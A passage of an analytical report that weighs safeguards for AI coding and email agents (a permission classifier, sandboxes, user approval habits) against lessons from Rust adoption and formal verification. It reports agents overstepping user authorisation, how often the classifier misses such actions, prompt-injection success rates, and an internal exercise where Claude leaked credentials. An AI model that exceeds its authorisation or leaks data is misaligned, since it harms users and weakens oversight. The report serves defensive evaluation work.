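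How users avoid prompts is stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites earlier Anthropic research in which users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising it.

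Programmers report similar habits in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 107 others about permissions. Only 47.7% of survey respondents said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true figures are probably worse.

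*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These reports can't show how risky that choice is, since people don't report sessions that go well, but they do show that some of the harm happens when users have turned the check off.

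### The classifier's early results

Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed about nine of the 52 overreaching ones (17%). With so few overreaching actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

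These results come from two stages. A fast filter checks each action and errs towards blocking, then the classifier reasons at more length about the actions the filter flagged. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted about ten more misses per hundred overreaching actions to avoid most of those needless blocks.

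This is a rare published example of a developer trading protection for capability, and the trade can be roughly priced. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, then in ten million actions the second stage lets through about 104 more dangerous ones and avoids about 810,000 needless blocks, or roughly 7,800 for each extra miss. If a needless block costs the user five cents, the trade is worthwhile as long as a missed dangerous action costs less than about $390 on average. If Anthropic made such a calculation, it hasn't published the figures it used.

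In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

Harder tasks produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Some of those were of a kind that the classifier doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The requests were deliberately ambiguous and the study tested the April version, so the figures don't describe ordinary use today, but they do show how much a classifier's effectiveness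 depends on its tasks.

### The test with 1,053 people

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they responded to permission prompts. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

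The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the testers caught only 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so adding a tired human reviewer behind the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%. The testers also got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

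The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the study is hard to apply to real work for several reasons. The testers had nothing of their own to lose. They also worked in a test environment, and 82.2% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, people who know that someone is watching may be more careful than usual.

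The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for a classifier to judge than the ambiguous requests Ji and colleagues used. The announcement doesn't report how often the classifier blocked commands by mistake in the same sessions, even though a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved each action separately refused about 60% of the overreaching ones. That is far more than Anthropic's testers refused, and the volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues also refused far more often. But harmful requests were common in both experiments, making up seven of the 18 actions in the first, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. Dangerous requests are rare in real work too, so the low refusal rate among Anthropic's testers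 is probably more realistic for routine approvals, though perhaps not for someone working on a live database.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs. A model graded the harm, and the percentages don't show how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

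The company has a commercial interest in these results. It sells the agent, built the classifier and designed the comparison. It wrote that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models for long tasks running for hours. It reported that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code submissions, although keener users may have adopted it first. Willison agreed that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation.

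### The commissioned injection test

Trajectory Labs ran the commissioned test in which no prompt injection succeeded against auto mode. That result doesn't show how much of the protection came from the classifier.

The 0.09% success rate without the classifier matches two successes in 2,160 attempts (720 attempts for each of the three models tested). The classifier could therefore have stopped about two attacks at most, so the test provides much more evidence about the models than about the classifier.

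The benefit of an automatic reviewer is clearer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access, and 5.83% when OpenAI's reviewing model checked its actions. OpenAI released a newer version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test also left out safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, so it doesn't show how the complete products compare.

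### The comparison with a sandbox is still missing

Anthropic's study shows that a classifier catches more dangerous commands than an inattentive person. The study didn't measure how many of the 1,053 commands a sandbox would have made harmless. A sandbox would stop a command from deleting files elsewhere on the computer but might let it delete the project, since the agent needs to change files there. The classifier might catch the command that deletes the project but miss the one that deletes files elsewhere.

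Users can also run auto mode inside a sandbox, so they don't have to choose between the two. It is useful for a developer to estimate how much harm gets past the classifier but would be contained by a sandbox. Anthropic's documentation describes the classifier as a control on each action, "not an isolation boundary", and says that isolation still adds protection when an agent runs unattended.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious task that looked like routine work. Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 repeated runs. The instructions came from the user, so defences that check for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have prevented the leak.

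Isolation has failed too. In Cowork, data once left through a network destination that the product needed to function. The virtual machine worked as intended, but a network filter that Anthropic had written allowed too much. Anthropic has since fixed the filter. The trusted base of a sandbox includes every such filter and setting.

### Protection adjusted for use

A developer can take account of users' choices with a simple formula:

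protection = share of use × effectiveness

Here protection is the share of all harm prevented, and effectiveness is the share prevented in sessions where the safeguard is on. Suppose, hypothetically, that a perfect sandbox is on in 40% of sessions and that a classifier that stops 89% of the harm is on in 90%:

- Sandbox: 0.40 × 1.00 = 40%
- Classifier: 0.90 × 0.89 = 80%

The imperfect safeguard prevents twice as much harm as the sandbox. The sandbox would need to be on in more than 80% of sessions to do better. The 89% comes from Anthropic's test, but the other figures are invented because Anthropic hasn't said how many sessions use the sandbox. The result also depends on the kind of work. If the classifier caught only 19% of dangerous actions, as in the test by Ji and colleagues, its protection would fall to 17%.

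Offering both the sandbox and the classifier prevents more harm than offering either alone. If everyone who uses the sandbox also uses the classifier, 40% of sessions have full protection, 50% have only the classifier and 10% have neither. Together they prevent 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.89, or about 85% of the harm.

### When the average misleads

The formula assumes that harm is spread evenly over sessions. Suppose instead that 10% of sessions carry 80% of the harm, and the sandbox is still on in 40% of sessions overall. The table shows how much harm it prevents, depending on which sessions those are:

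| Where users switch the sandbox on | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| At random | 40% |
| In every high-risk session and a third of the others | 87% |
| Only in low-risk sessions | 9% |

In the second row, the sandbox beats the classifier's 80% without any increase in use. The third row describes a real danger for Claude Code, because the tools that fail inside the sandbox include those that connect to databases and servers. A developer should therefore weight use by the harm at stake, not just count sessions.

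The formula also fails against targeted attackers, who can look for customers who have switched the sandbox off or keep trying against a safeguard that sometimes fails. On one public benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. When a correctly configured sandbox is on, it blocks every attempt at something it forbids, however many times the attacker tries.

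The reasoning also fails when a single session could be catastrophic. Suppose a company's agents attempt ten potentially ruinous actions a year. With the classifier in the example, each has about a 20% chance of getting through, so the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 89%. With the optional sandbox, it is over 99.9%. The classifier still ranks higher, but neither is acceptable. The company needs a safeguard that is on in every session where such an action is possible, or agents that don't have the access to attempt one.

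Administrators can require Claude Code's sandbox for all their programmers, make the agent refuse to start without it, and stop the agent from retrying failed commands outside it. This raises use to nearly 100% for the commands that the sandbox covers, but people who would have switched it off now have to work with all its limitations. A developer who measures capability cost only among volunteers will underestimate it, because the people who lose the most have already opted out.

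### Estimating use before launch

The developer of the email agent could offer the guarantee as an option to some trial customers and as the default to others. For each session, the developer should record whether the guarantee was on, which tools the user had exempted and how much harm the session could have done. The trial should last months, because Claude Code users used automatic approval more as they gained experience.

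Low use also raises the cost of each protected task. Engineering work that would cost $0.20 per task if users always kept the guarantee on costs $0.50 per protected task if they keep it on for only 40% of tasks. When customers switch the guarantee off, the developer should find out which task they were trying to do, because fixing one incompatible tool may add more protection than strengthening the proof.

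## Forecast the cost from the history of memory-safe languages

So far the email developer has judged the guarantee by the capability loss it can measure today. That loss may shrink, so a developer that rejects the guarantee now may be rejecting one that would sacrifice little capability in a few years. Memory safety is a useful precedent because programmers thought its cost was too high for decades, and Google has published what it cost once the company adopted it.

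### How Rust rules out memory errors

A memory error happens when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. In a spatial error, the program runs past the end of a block of data. In a temporal error, it uses a block that it has already given up. Attackers exploit both kinds to steal data or take over a machine, and C and C++ mostly leave it to the programmer to avoid them. *Safe Systems Programming in Rust*, an introduction to the Rust language, gives this example of a temporal error:

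1. A C++ program stores the numbers 10 and 11 in a growable list and creates a pointer, which is a stored memory address, to the 11.
2. The program adds a 12. If the list has no room left, the program moves all the numbers to a larger block and gives up the old one.
3. The program reads through the pointer, which still holds the old address. Something else may now occupy that memory.

Rust's compiler rejects the equivalent Rust code before it can run. In Rust, every piece of data has one owner, and the compiler frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the data for a limited period, called a lifetime, during which either any number of borrowers may read the data or a single borrower may change it. In the example, the pointer borrows the list from step 1 to step 3, so adding the 12 in step 2 breaks the rule by changing the list while it is borrowed.

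Rust's compiler often can't tell in advance whether a calculated position falls inside a list, so Rust checks the position while the program runs and stops the program if the position is out of bounds. Locks, which let several parts of a program take turns changing the same data, also rely on run-time checks.

These rules also exclude some correct programs. The C++ example works whenever the list has a spare slot, but Rust always rejects it. The core rules also don't allow a doubly linked list, in which each item points to both of its neighbours. For such cases, Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for what the compiler can't check. Those blocks are part of the trusted base. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) reports that programmers regularly get them wrong, and cites a collection of more than 900 known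 vulnerabilities in public Rust code, though that count isn't limited to memory errors.

### Why developers refused the cost

Java and similar languages already prevented most memory errors, but they gave programmers less control over memory and often ran more slowly. Operating systems and browsers stayed in C and C++. The computer scientist John Regehr, in *Memory Safe C/C++*, a 2013 blog post, asked why nobody at least added safety checks to that existing code. He considered four explanations:

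- The slowdown really did cost more than the vulnerabilities.
- It cost less, but people paid for the slowdown immediately and for the vulnerabilities later.
- The tools crashed too often or raised false alarms.
- People were used to unsafe code.

The replies to his post support several of these. A developer of one leading research tool reported that full memory safety roughly doubled a program's running time and that the prototype was almost certainly not robust enough for Firefox. Another reader wrote that Firefox's engineers tracked down slowdowns of 1%. Protections that slowed programs by more than about 10% rarely came into wide use. Several readers thought the answer was to hire better programmers.

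Rewriting everything in a safe language looked even worse. In *Safety at Scale*, Yasuda (2025) put Google's C++ at about a billion lines and its developers at about ten thousand, both to the nearest power of ten, which is 100,000 lines per developer. Assuming, for illustration, that each developer rewrote 100 lines a day, the rewrite would take all of them about four years, and they would build nothing new in that time. Few programmers knew Rust, either. *MISRust* (2026) still lists its steep learning curve among the obstacles in safety-critical industries, along with old code and immature tools.

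### Android put the guarantee in new code

Around 2019, Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages and left most old code alone. In 2024, Google reported that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, although most of the code was still memory-unsafe. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time.

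The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell over the period, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so their share didn't fall only because other vulnerabilities increased. The decline can't all be attributed to Rust, because Java and Kotlin are memory-safe too and Google was improving its C++ code at the same time.

The decline was fast because flaws are concentrated in new code. If people find and fix flaws at a steady rate, the density of flaws in code that is t years old is

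density = initial density × e^(−t/λ)

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. Google uses λ = 2.5 years for Android and Chromium, so five-year-old code has e², or about 7.4, times fewer flaws per line than new code. A separate study of open-source projects implies a factor of 3.4. By the first figure, writing one new line in Rust instead of C++ avoids as many flaws as rewriting about seven five-year-old lines. The estimate covers only flaws that somebody eventually found, so it can't show how many remain in old code.

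Google also simulated a codebase that doubles every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to safe languages. In the simulation, the number of memory vulnerabilities fell even though the amount of unsafe code grew. A full rewrite would have cost far more and taken longer to produce the same early benefit.

### Fewer rollbacks and quicker reviews

By 2025, Android's developers were adding about as much Rust as C++, so Google could compare the two. The team had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in code review, and they needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size. The original case for Rust was based on security and didn't include these benefits.

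Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers and checked that the differences persisted over several years. But Google didn't assign projects to languages at random. If teams tend to choose Rust for new, self-contained components, changes to those components would cause less trouble in any language. The published charts also omit absolute rates. If the C++ rollback rate is 4%, a fourfold reduction saves 30 rollbacks in every 1,000 changes, but if the rate is 0.4%, it saves only three.

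*Embedded Rust or C Firmware?* (2026) followed two teams that wrote firmware with the same functions for an industrial device, one in Rust and one in C. It concluded that Rust is "a safe choice today" on such hardware. But each language had only one team, so differences between the teams could explain many of the findings.

### One flaw in five million lines

Vander Stoep reports that the density of memory vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code is less than a thousandth of that in its C and C++ code. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, while the C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million.

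Chance can't explain a difference this large, even though the estimate for Rust is based on a single flaw. The 95% range for a count of one extends up to about 5.6. At that value, Rust would have 1.1 flaws per million lines, still about 900 times fewer than C and C++.

Undiscovered flaws are a bigger concern. Suppose flaws in Rust come to light as quickly as flaws in C++, and the typical line of Rust is two years old. People would then have found about 55% of the Rust flaws (1 − e^(−2/2.5)), so the true density would be about twice the estimate. The correction would be larger if attackers and researchers have spent less effort on the Rust code. Some of the difference may also come from what the code does rather than its language, for example if the C++ includes more of the components that process hostile files.

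Unsafe blocks make up about 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines. At the C++ rate they would contain about 200 flaws, but Google had found one. Even if ten times as many were undiscovered, unsafe Rust would have about a twentieth as many flaws per line as C++. Vander Stoep suggests that extra scrutiny and the remaining compiler checks help to explain the lower rate.

That one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images. Google fixed it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator would have stopped an attacker from exploiting it. Google still uses such protections alongside Rust.

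### Bounds checks for existing C++

Old C++ code will remain in use for many years, so Google also added run-time checks to it. A hardened version of the standard C++ library checks that each access to a common data structure, such as a list, stays within its bounds. If an access falls outside them, the program stops instead of silently corrupting memory.

Yasuda recalled that Google's engineers had expected the checks to slow live services too much. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports an average slowdown of 0.30% across the company's services. Yasuda gave the same figure in 2025, but both accounts rely on Google's own measurements. Even a slowdown this small can be expensive, since a company with 100,000 servers would need about 300 more to make up for it.

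Several groups helped keep the slowdown from bounds checks low. If a loop reads every item in a list of a million, a simple checker would test all million positions, but a good compiler can test only the first and last because the positions run in order. Compiler engineers already had a reason to make such improvements for Rust and other languages with built-in bounds checks, and C++ could use the same compiler technology. Apple contributed an efficient version of the checks. Google optimised them further using records of how programs run, and removed one unnecessary check, which cut the slowdown from 0.35% to 0.30%. In a handful of places where speed was critical, programmers kept unchecked access after a safety review.

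Google introduced the checks in stages between late 2022 and 2024, first in tests, then in pre-production systems, then in a few live services and finally in nearly all of them. They exposed more than 1,000 bugs, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. Crashes from invalid memory access fell by 30%. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google staff attacked the company's systems.

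Much of the drop in memory safety's overhead, from a doubled running time in 2013 to 0.3%, came from choosing a narrower guarantee. The research tool covered every pointer and also caught temporal errors, whereas the hardened library covers only spatial errors in standard data structures. Yasuda reported that run-time protection against use-after-free errors still has several times the overhead of bounds checking. Google instead extended the compiler's warnings about such errors, and these warnings would have prevented about 17% of those Google detected in live services.

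### Government pressure and adoption in 2026

In late 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI set a deadline of 1 January 2026 for software makers to comply with their guidelines on memory safety, as Crouse (2024), in *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, reported. The guidance is voluntary. In the January 2025 update, on the website of the FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, the agencies call it "dangerous" to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in C or C++ if a safe alternative is readily available. For existing products, they want a published plan. The agencies therefore also put new code first. In a June 2025 report, CISA and the National Security Agency accepted that unsafe languages sometimes "remain practical necessities", according to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*

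Most large systems had moved only partway by late 2026. The table draws on Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026):

| Project | How it adopted Rust | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Android | New code | About 5 million lines, beside C and C++ |
| Linux kernel | New code | 120,019 of 31 million lines (0.39%), more than half of them third-party packages |
| Windows | Small components | No plan for a full rewrite |
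| Ubuntu 26.10 | Replacement | All the core command-line tools |
| Bun, a JavaScript tool | Replacement | 535,496 lines, moved from another language |

A Microsoft engineer wrote in the Rust Foundation's *Guest Post* of September 2026 that Rust is now among the best-supported languages for internal work at Microsoft, but that C++ still dominates there. Rust's share of the code can understate its benefit when a team chooses the right places to use it. In April, Google announced that it had put a Rust parser for internet address lookups into the Pixel 10's modem, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*. The parser is small, but it handles data from outside the phone.

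AI is reducing the time it takes to rewrite code. AI agents moved Bun to Rust in 11 days, while Microsoft had needed about six months to move 154,000 lines of a text-display library. This weakens one reason for starting with new code rather than rewriting old code, but translated code can contain new mistakes. An audit of Ubuntu's replacement tools found 113 issues, none of them memory errors. One flaw let the delete command bypass the guard against erasing the whole system.

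Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, similarly said that Rust fixes a few easy bugs but not errors of logic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior Linux developer, thinks Rust would have prevented about 80% of the kernel's past vulnerabilities. Both could be right, because most of the kernel's flaws are small memory mistakes, while the ones that have recently made headlines were errors of logic.

### Applying this to the email agent

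Early prototypes made bounds checking look slower than it eventually became, because few people had worked on speeding it up. Regehr had predicted that research would accelerate once a safe system had many users. An information-flow system such as FIDES is at a similar early stage, so its overhead could fall considerably, especially if many developers share the same framework. The email developer shouldn't assume that this will happen by itself. For bounds checking, it took work by Google, a large company with a direct interest in every fraction of a percent of overhead.

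Starting with new features would also help. If the developer plans to add supplier payments next year, it could build that tool with labels and policy checks from the start and leave the existing search feature as it is. Engineers would only have to label the new tool and the data that reaches it, and no customer would lose an ability they already had. Adding the same checks later would mean tracing data through old code and disrupting some customers' routines.

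The price per task should also include savings unrelated to attacks. If a fixed policy engine reduces the security review that each new tool needs, the developer can subtract the money saved. For example, saving 20 hours on each of 50 new tools a year at $100 an hour comes to $100,000, or $0.08 per task at 1.2 million tasks a year. That would cut the invented price from $0.30 to $0.22. Android's figures are a reason to look for such savings, but they don't show that agents will produce any.

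### A refused task is not a slower program

A bounds check slightly slows a correct program without changing its results, and the company can make up for the lost speed by buying more servers. If FIDES blocks a legitimate message, though, adding computing power won't get it sent.

Rust's compiler rejects some correct programs, but a programmer can fix the code once, before release, for all its users. An agent receives a new request each time, so a refusal reaches the user, who may have no other way to do the task. Exceptions also tend to get less scrutiny with agents. An expert can take the time to review a block of unsafe Rust, which other programmers can then reuse, but an agent's exception is often an approval that a busy person gives in seconds.

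The developer should therefore forecast that only the loss from the mechanism can shrink towards zero, because the policy will still block some tasks as agents improve. On AgentDojo, the FIDES policy prevents an agent from completing about 21% of the tasks. As unrestricted agents approach a perfect score, the gap between them and agents under the policy would approach 21 percentage points, unless the developer relaxes the policy or people approve the blocked steps.

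An AI agent's old features won't become safer with age the way old code does. Android's old C++ improved because each fix removed a flaw for good. An email agent reads new messages from strangers every day, and the weakness that lets it mistake data for instructions is in the language model, not in a line of code that someone can fix. An unguarded feature that can send data out may be as exposed after five years as it was at launch. The developer can still protect new features first, but it needs to set a date for protecting the dangerous old ones.

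## Forecast the cost from the history of formally verified software

Rust prevents memory errors, but a program without them can still send an email to the wrong person. Formal verification can rule out that kind of mistake as well, but it takes much more work. Several projects have published how much work it took them, so the email developer can use their records to forecast how much it would take to prove its policy engine correct.

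### How a proof covers every input

A formally verified program comes with a specification, which states exactly what the program must do, and a proof that the code meets it. A proof checker, itself a fairly small program, confirms every step. Suppose the email agent has a function that decides whether a message may go out:

1. The specification requires the function to return "allow" if every recipient belongs to S, the set of permitted readers, and "block" otherwise.
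2. The code goes through the list of recipients. It returns "block" at the first one outside S, and "allow" if it reaches the end.
3. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true while the code runs. Here the invariant is that every recipient checked so far belongs to S. This is true at the start, when the code has checked nobody, and it stays true because the code stops at the first outsider. At the end of the list the code has checked everybody, so "allow" is the right answer.

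This proof covers lists of any length, while testing covers only the particular lists tried. If the specification had required only that the function never allow a message to an outsider, a function that blocked every message would have met it.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can undermine everything else. seL4 is a very small kernel whose designers completed a proof of its C code in 2009. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and the proof has 200,000 lines. The proof does not cover about 1,200 lines of assembly and start-up code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel.

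Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse and 11 into the proof specific to seL4. The proof took five times as much work as the kernel, or nine times with the tools and libraries included. Klein and colleagues expected that a second kernel of the same kind would need 8 person-years including its proof, twice what a standard cost model predicts for an ordinary kernel of that size.

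Whether that is expensive depends on how a company would otherwise check its code. Klein and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a strict security certification. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $87 million and provide less assurance than the proof. Proving code might therefore save money for a company that already pays for such certification, but it would cost several times more than shipping after ordinary testing.

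Student projects and work on a second version had found 16 defects in the C code before the main verification began, and verification found another 144. Most of these were simple slips, such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The effort needed to prove later changes varies widely. One new system call, which combined existing ones, took a day to write and less than a person-week to verify. Another change altered less than 5% of the code but broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. A developer that changes its email agent every month should worry more about the effort of updating the proof than about the effort of writing the first one.

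The seL4 kernel lost little speed. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Performance* page, the original aim was to be no more than 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time. In 2009, seL4 took 224 processor cycles to pass a message one way, about 9% more than the 206 taken by a rival with hand-written assembly code. This fast version was not yet part of the verified code, though Klein and colleagues expected no difficulty in adding it. An earlier attempt at UCLA in the 1970s had made its kernel ten times slower to simplify the proof.

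By 2025, seL4 passed messages much faster than some unverified kernels. In *Why change the kernel ...?*, Heiser (2025), who helped create seL4, reports 986 cycles for a message and its reply, compared with 2,717 for Fiasco.OC and 8,157 for Google's Zircon. seL4 probably owes its lead more to its minimal design than to the proof, but the proof evidently hasn't prevented years of tuning.

Users give up features instead. The verified version runs on only one processor core and has no file system, networking or device drivers, so a customer has to build those or take them from another project. Heiser (2026) says in *seL4* that this slowed adoption for more than a decade, because few people knew how to design a good system on top of something so minimal. Most successful products came from teams that worked with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of the creators' university.

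Those products now include NIO's electric cars, a voice system for air traffic controllers, and defence systems. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* describes a test on an unmanned helicopter in flight. Professional hackers had full access to its camera system and could crash that system, but they couldn't reach the flight controls. The kernel's proof covers this kind of harm because it guarantees that programs are isolated from each other, though it doesn't guarantee the quality of each program.

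### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and a bug in the compiler can put an error into a correct program. The CompCert compiler for C comes with a proof that the translated program behaves as the source code specifies.

Random testing supports CompCert's proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* page quotes a 2011 study that tested compilers on randomly generated programs. The testers spent about six processor-years on CompCert, and the version then in development was the only compiler they tested that they could not make produce wrong code. The proof doesn't cover all of CompCert, however, and a 2023 release fixed minor problems in the unverified part that first reads the source code.

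CompCert produces slower code than the compilers most programmers use. According to a product factsheet from the reseller Indes, its output runs about as fast as that of GCC, a popular free compiler, at optimisation level 1. Programmers usually compile finished software at a higher level, which makes it faster.

Aircraft have a different baseline, because makers of the most critical flight software have often switched compiler optimisation off to show regulators that the compiled program matches the source. CompCert lets them switch some of it back on. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, a team that included Airbus engineers, evaluated CompCert for this purpose by measuring the longest time flight software could take to run. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful Qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* adds that checks on the source code can replace some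 tests of the compiled program.

In March 2026, CompCert was qualified for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, 18 years after its first public release. The project's website calls the qualification "a huge effort" and says it was the first time a maker of critical avionics could claim certification credit for using a compiler. The proof had existed for most of that time, so the delay shows how much work can remain after a proof is finished.

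### Cryptography that is both proved and fast

In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues call the EverCrypt libraries perhaps the most notable verified software in industrial use, because Firefox and the Linux kernel both contain code from them. Cryptography suits formal verification unusually well because a published standard defines exactly what each function must compute, and the functions are short and seldom change.

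Proof can also make faster code acceptable. Fast cryptographic code uses tricks that human reviewers find hard to check. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, raised the throughput of RSA encryption by up to 94% on one of the company's own processors, then proved that the faster code was correct. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, give this as an example of proof being worth the effort. The speedup came from the optimisation, but without the proof a cautious team might have kept the slower code.

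Some cases bring a smaller gain, or none. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* reports that its verified code for encrypting stored data ran about as fast as the original on typical inputs, or slightly faster. The guarantee also removed no features.

### Amazon checks many designs and proves a few programs

Amazon's engineers first used formal methods on designs, starting in 2011, according to the 2015 article *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. An engineer describes a system in a language called TLA+, and a program called a model checker tests whether the design can reach a state that breaks a rule. This finds subtle mistakes in the design but doesn't check whether the code follows it.

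Many engineers struggled with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than programming. AWS therefore turned to P, a language its programmers found more familiar, which describes a system as machines that send each other messages. Brooker and Desai report that teams behind several of the company's main storage and database services have used P. By modelling one database's commit protocol, engineers found a way to commit in 1.5 network round trips instead of 2. AWS reserves full proof for critical security boundaries, such as the software that decides who may access what.

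That software answers more than a billion requests a second. AWS spent four years building a verified replacement, which went live in 2024 with about 2,750 lines of code written to be verified and 13,100 lines of specification, proof and descriptions of outside libraries. The ratio is about five to one, compared with roughly 20 to one for the first version of seL4. Chakarov and colleagues wrote the program in Dafny, the language that Moon and Varshney also used, because Java verification tools couldn't handle the old code.

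The new engine is three times faster. Some of that speedup probably came from rewriting a program more than a decade old, which would have helped even without a proof. But the engineers also kept optimising the new code, and no optimisation ever changed an answer when they compared the two engines on live traffic.

The comparison exposed seven mistakes in the specification. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the specification and proofs, assuming that nobody needed such precision. As a result, the new engine gave a different answer from the old one in some circumstances, and the team had to restore this small capability. No proof could have caught the mistake, because the code matched the specification exactly.

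In June 2026, AWS released a verified component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi announced it as part of "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor" (a hypervisor is the program that runs virtual machines). But the proofs cover only the isolation code, which engineers split off from the rest of the hypervisor so that they could verify it, as Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains. Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, which cover the main operations on virtual machines but not yet the management of some hardware devices.

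### What the adopters shared

| Case | What the team verified | Source of the specification | Why failure is costly | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 7,500 lines of C | Written with the kernel | Every program on the machine depends on it | About 9% slower than the best rival in 2009, faster than several now |
| CompCert | Most of a C compiler | The C language standard | It can corrupt correct flight software | Similar to GCC at level 1 |
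| Cryptography at AWS | Single functions | Published standards | Errors expose customers' data | The same or faster |
| AWS authorisation | 2,750 lines of Dafny | The old engine's behaviour | Wrong answers expose or block customers' data | Three times faster |

All four teams verified something small whose failure would hurt many users. Starting with a clear specification helped but wasn't essential, since AWS reconstructed one from an old program. CompCert is the only project for which regulation clearly mattered. Speed was a strong argument for verification at AWS, where a small saving on each request adds up over a billion requests a second. The email agent's policy engine is also small, and its failure would also hurt many users, but its specification would be new and no regulator requires a proof.

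These are also the projects that succeeded, which makes the record look better than it is. The UCLA project completed 90% of its specifications but only 20% of its proofs in five person-years. Another project of the same period never completed a substantial proof of its code.

### Why most software stayed unverified

Size is the most obvious reason. Heiser cites evidence that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A conventional kernel has about a thousand times as much code as seL4. If its specification were also a thousand times larger, its proof would take a million times as much effort, or 11 million person-years. Splitting the kernel into a thousand equal, independent modules could in theory reduce that to 11,000 person-years, but real modules are rarely independent.

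Amazon chose not to verify ShardStore, the program that stores customers' data on disks for its S3 service. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* says that full verification can take up to ten times the effort of building a system, which was not practical for S3. The engineers still wrote specifications and used them to check the results of many random tests. This gave them part of the benefit of a specification without a proof, and a developer that lacks the resources to verify its whole agent could do the same.

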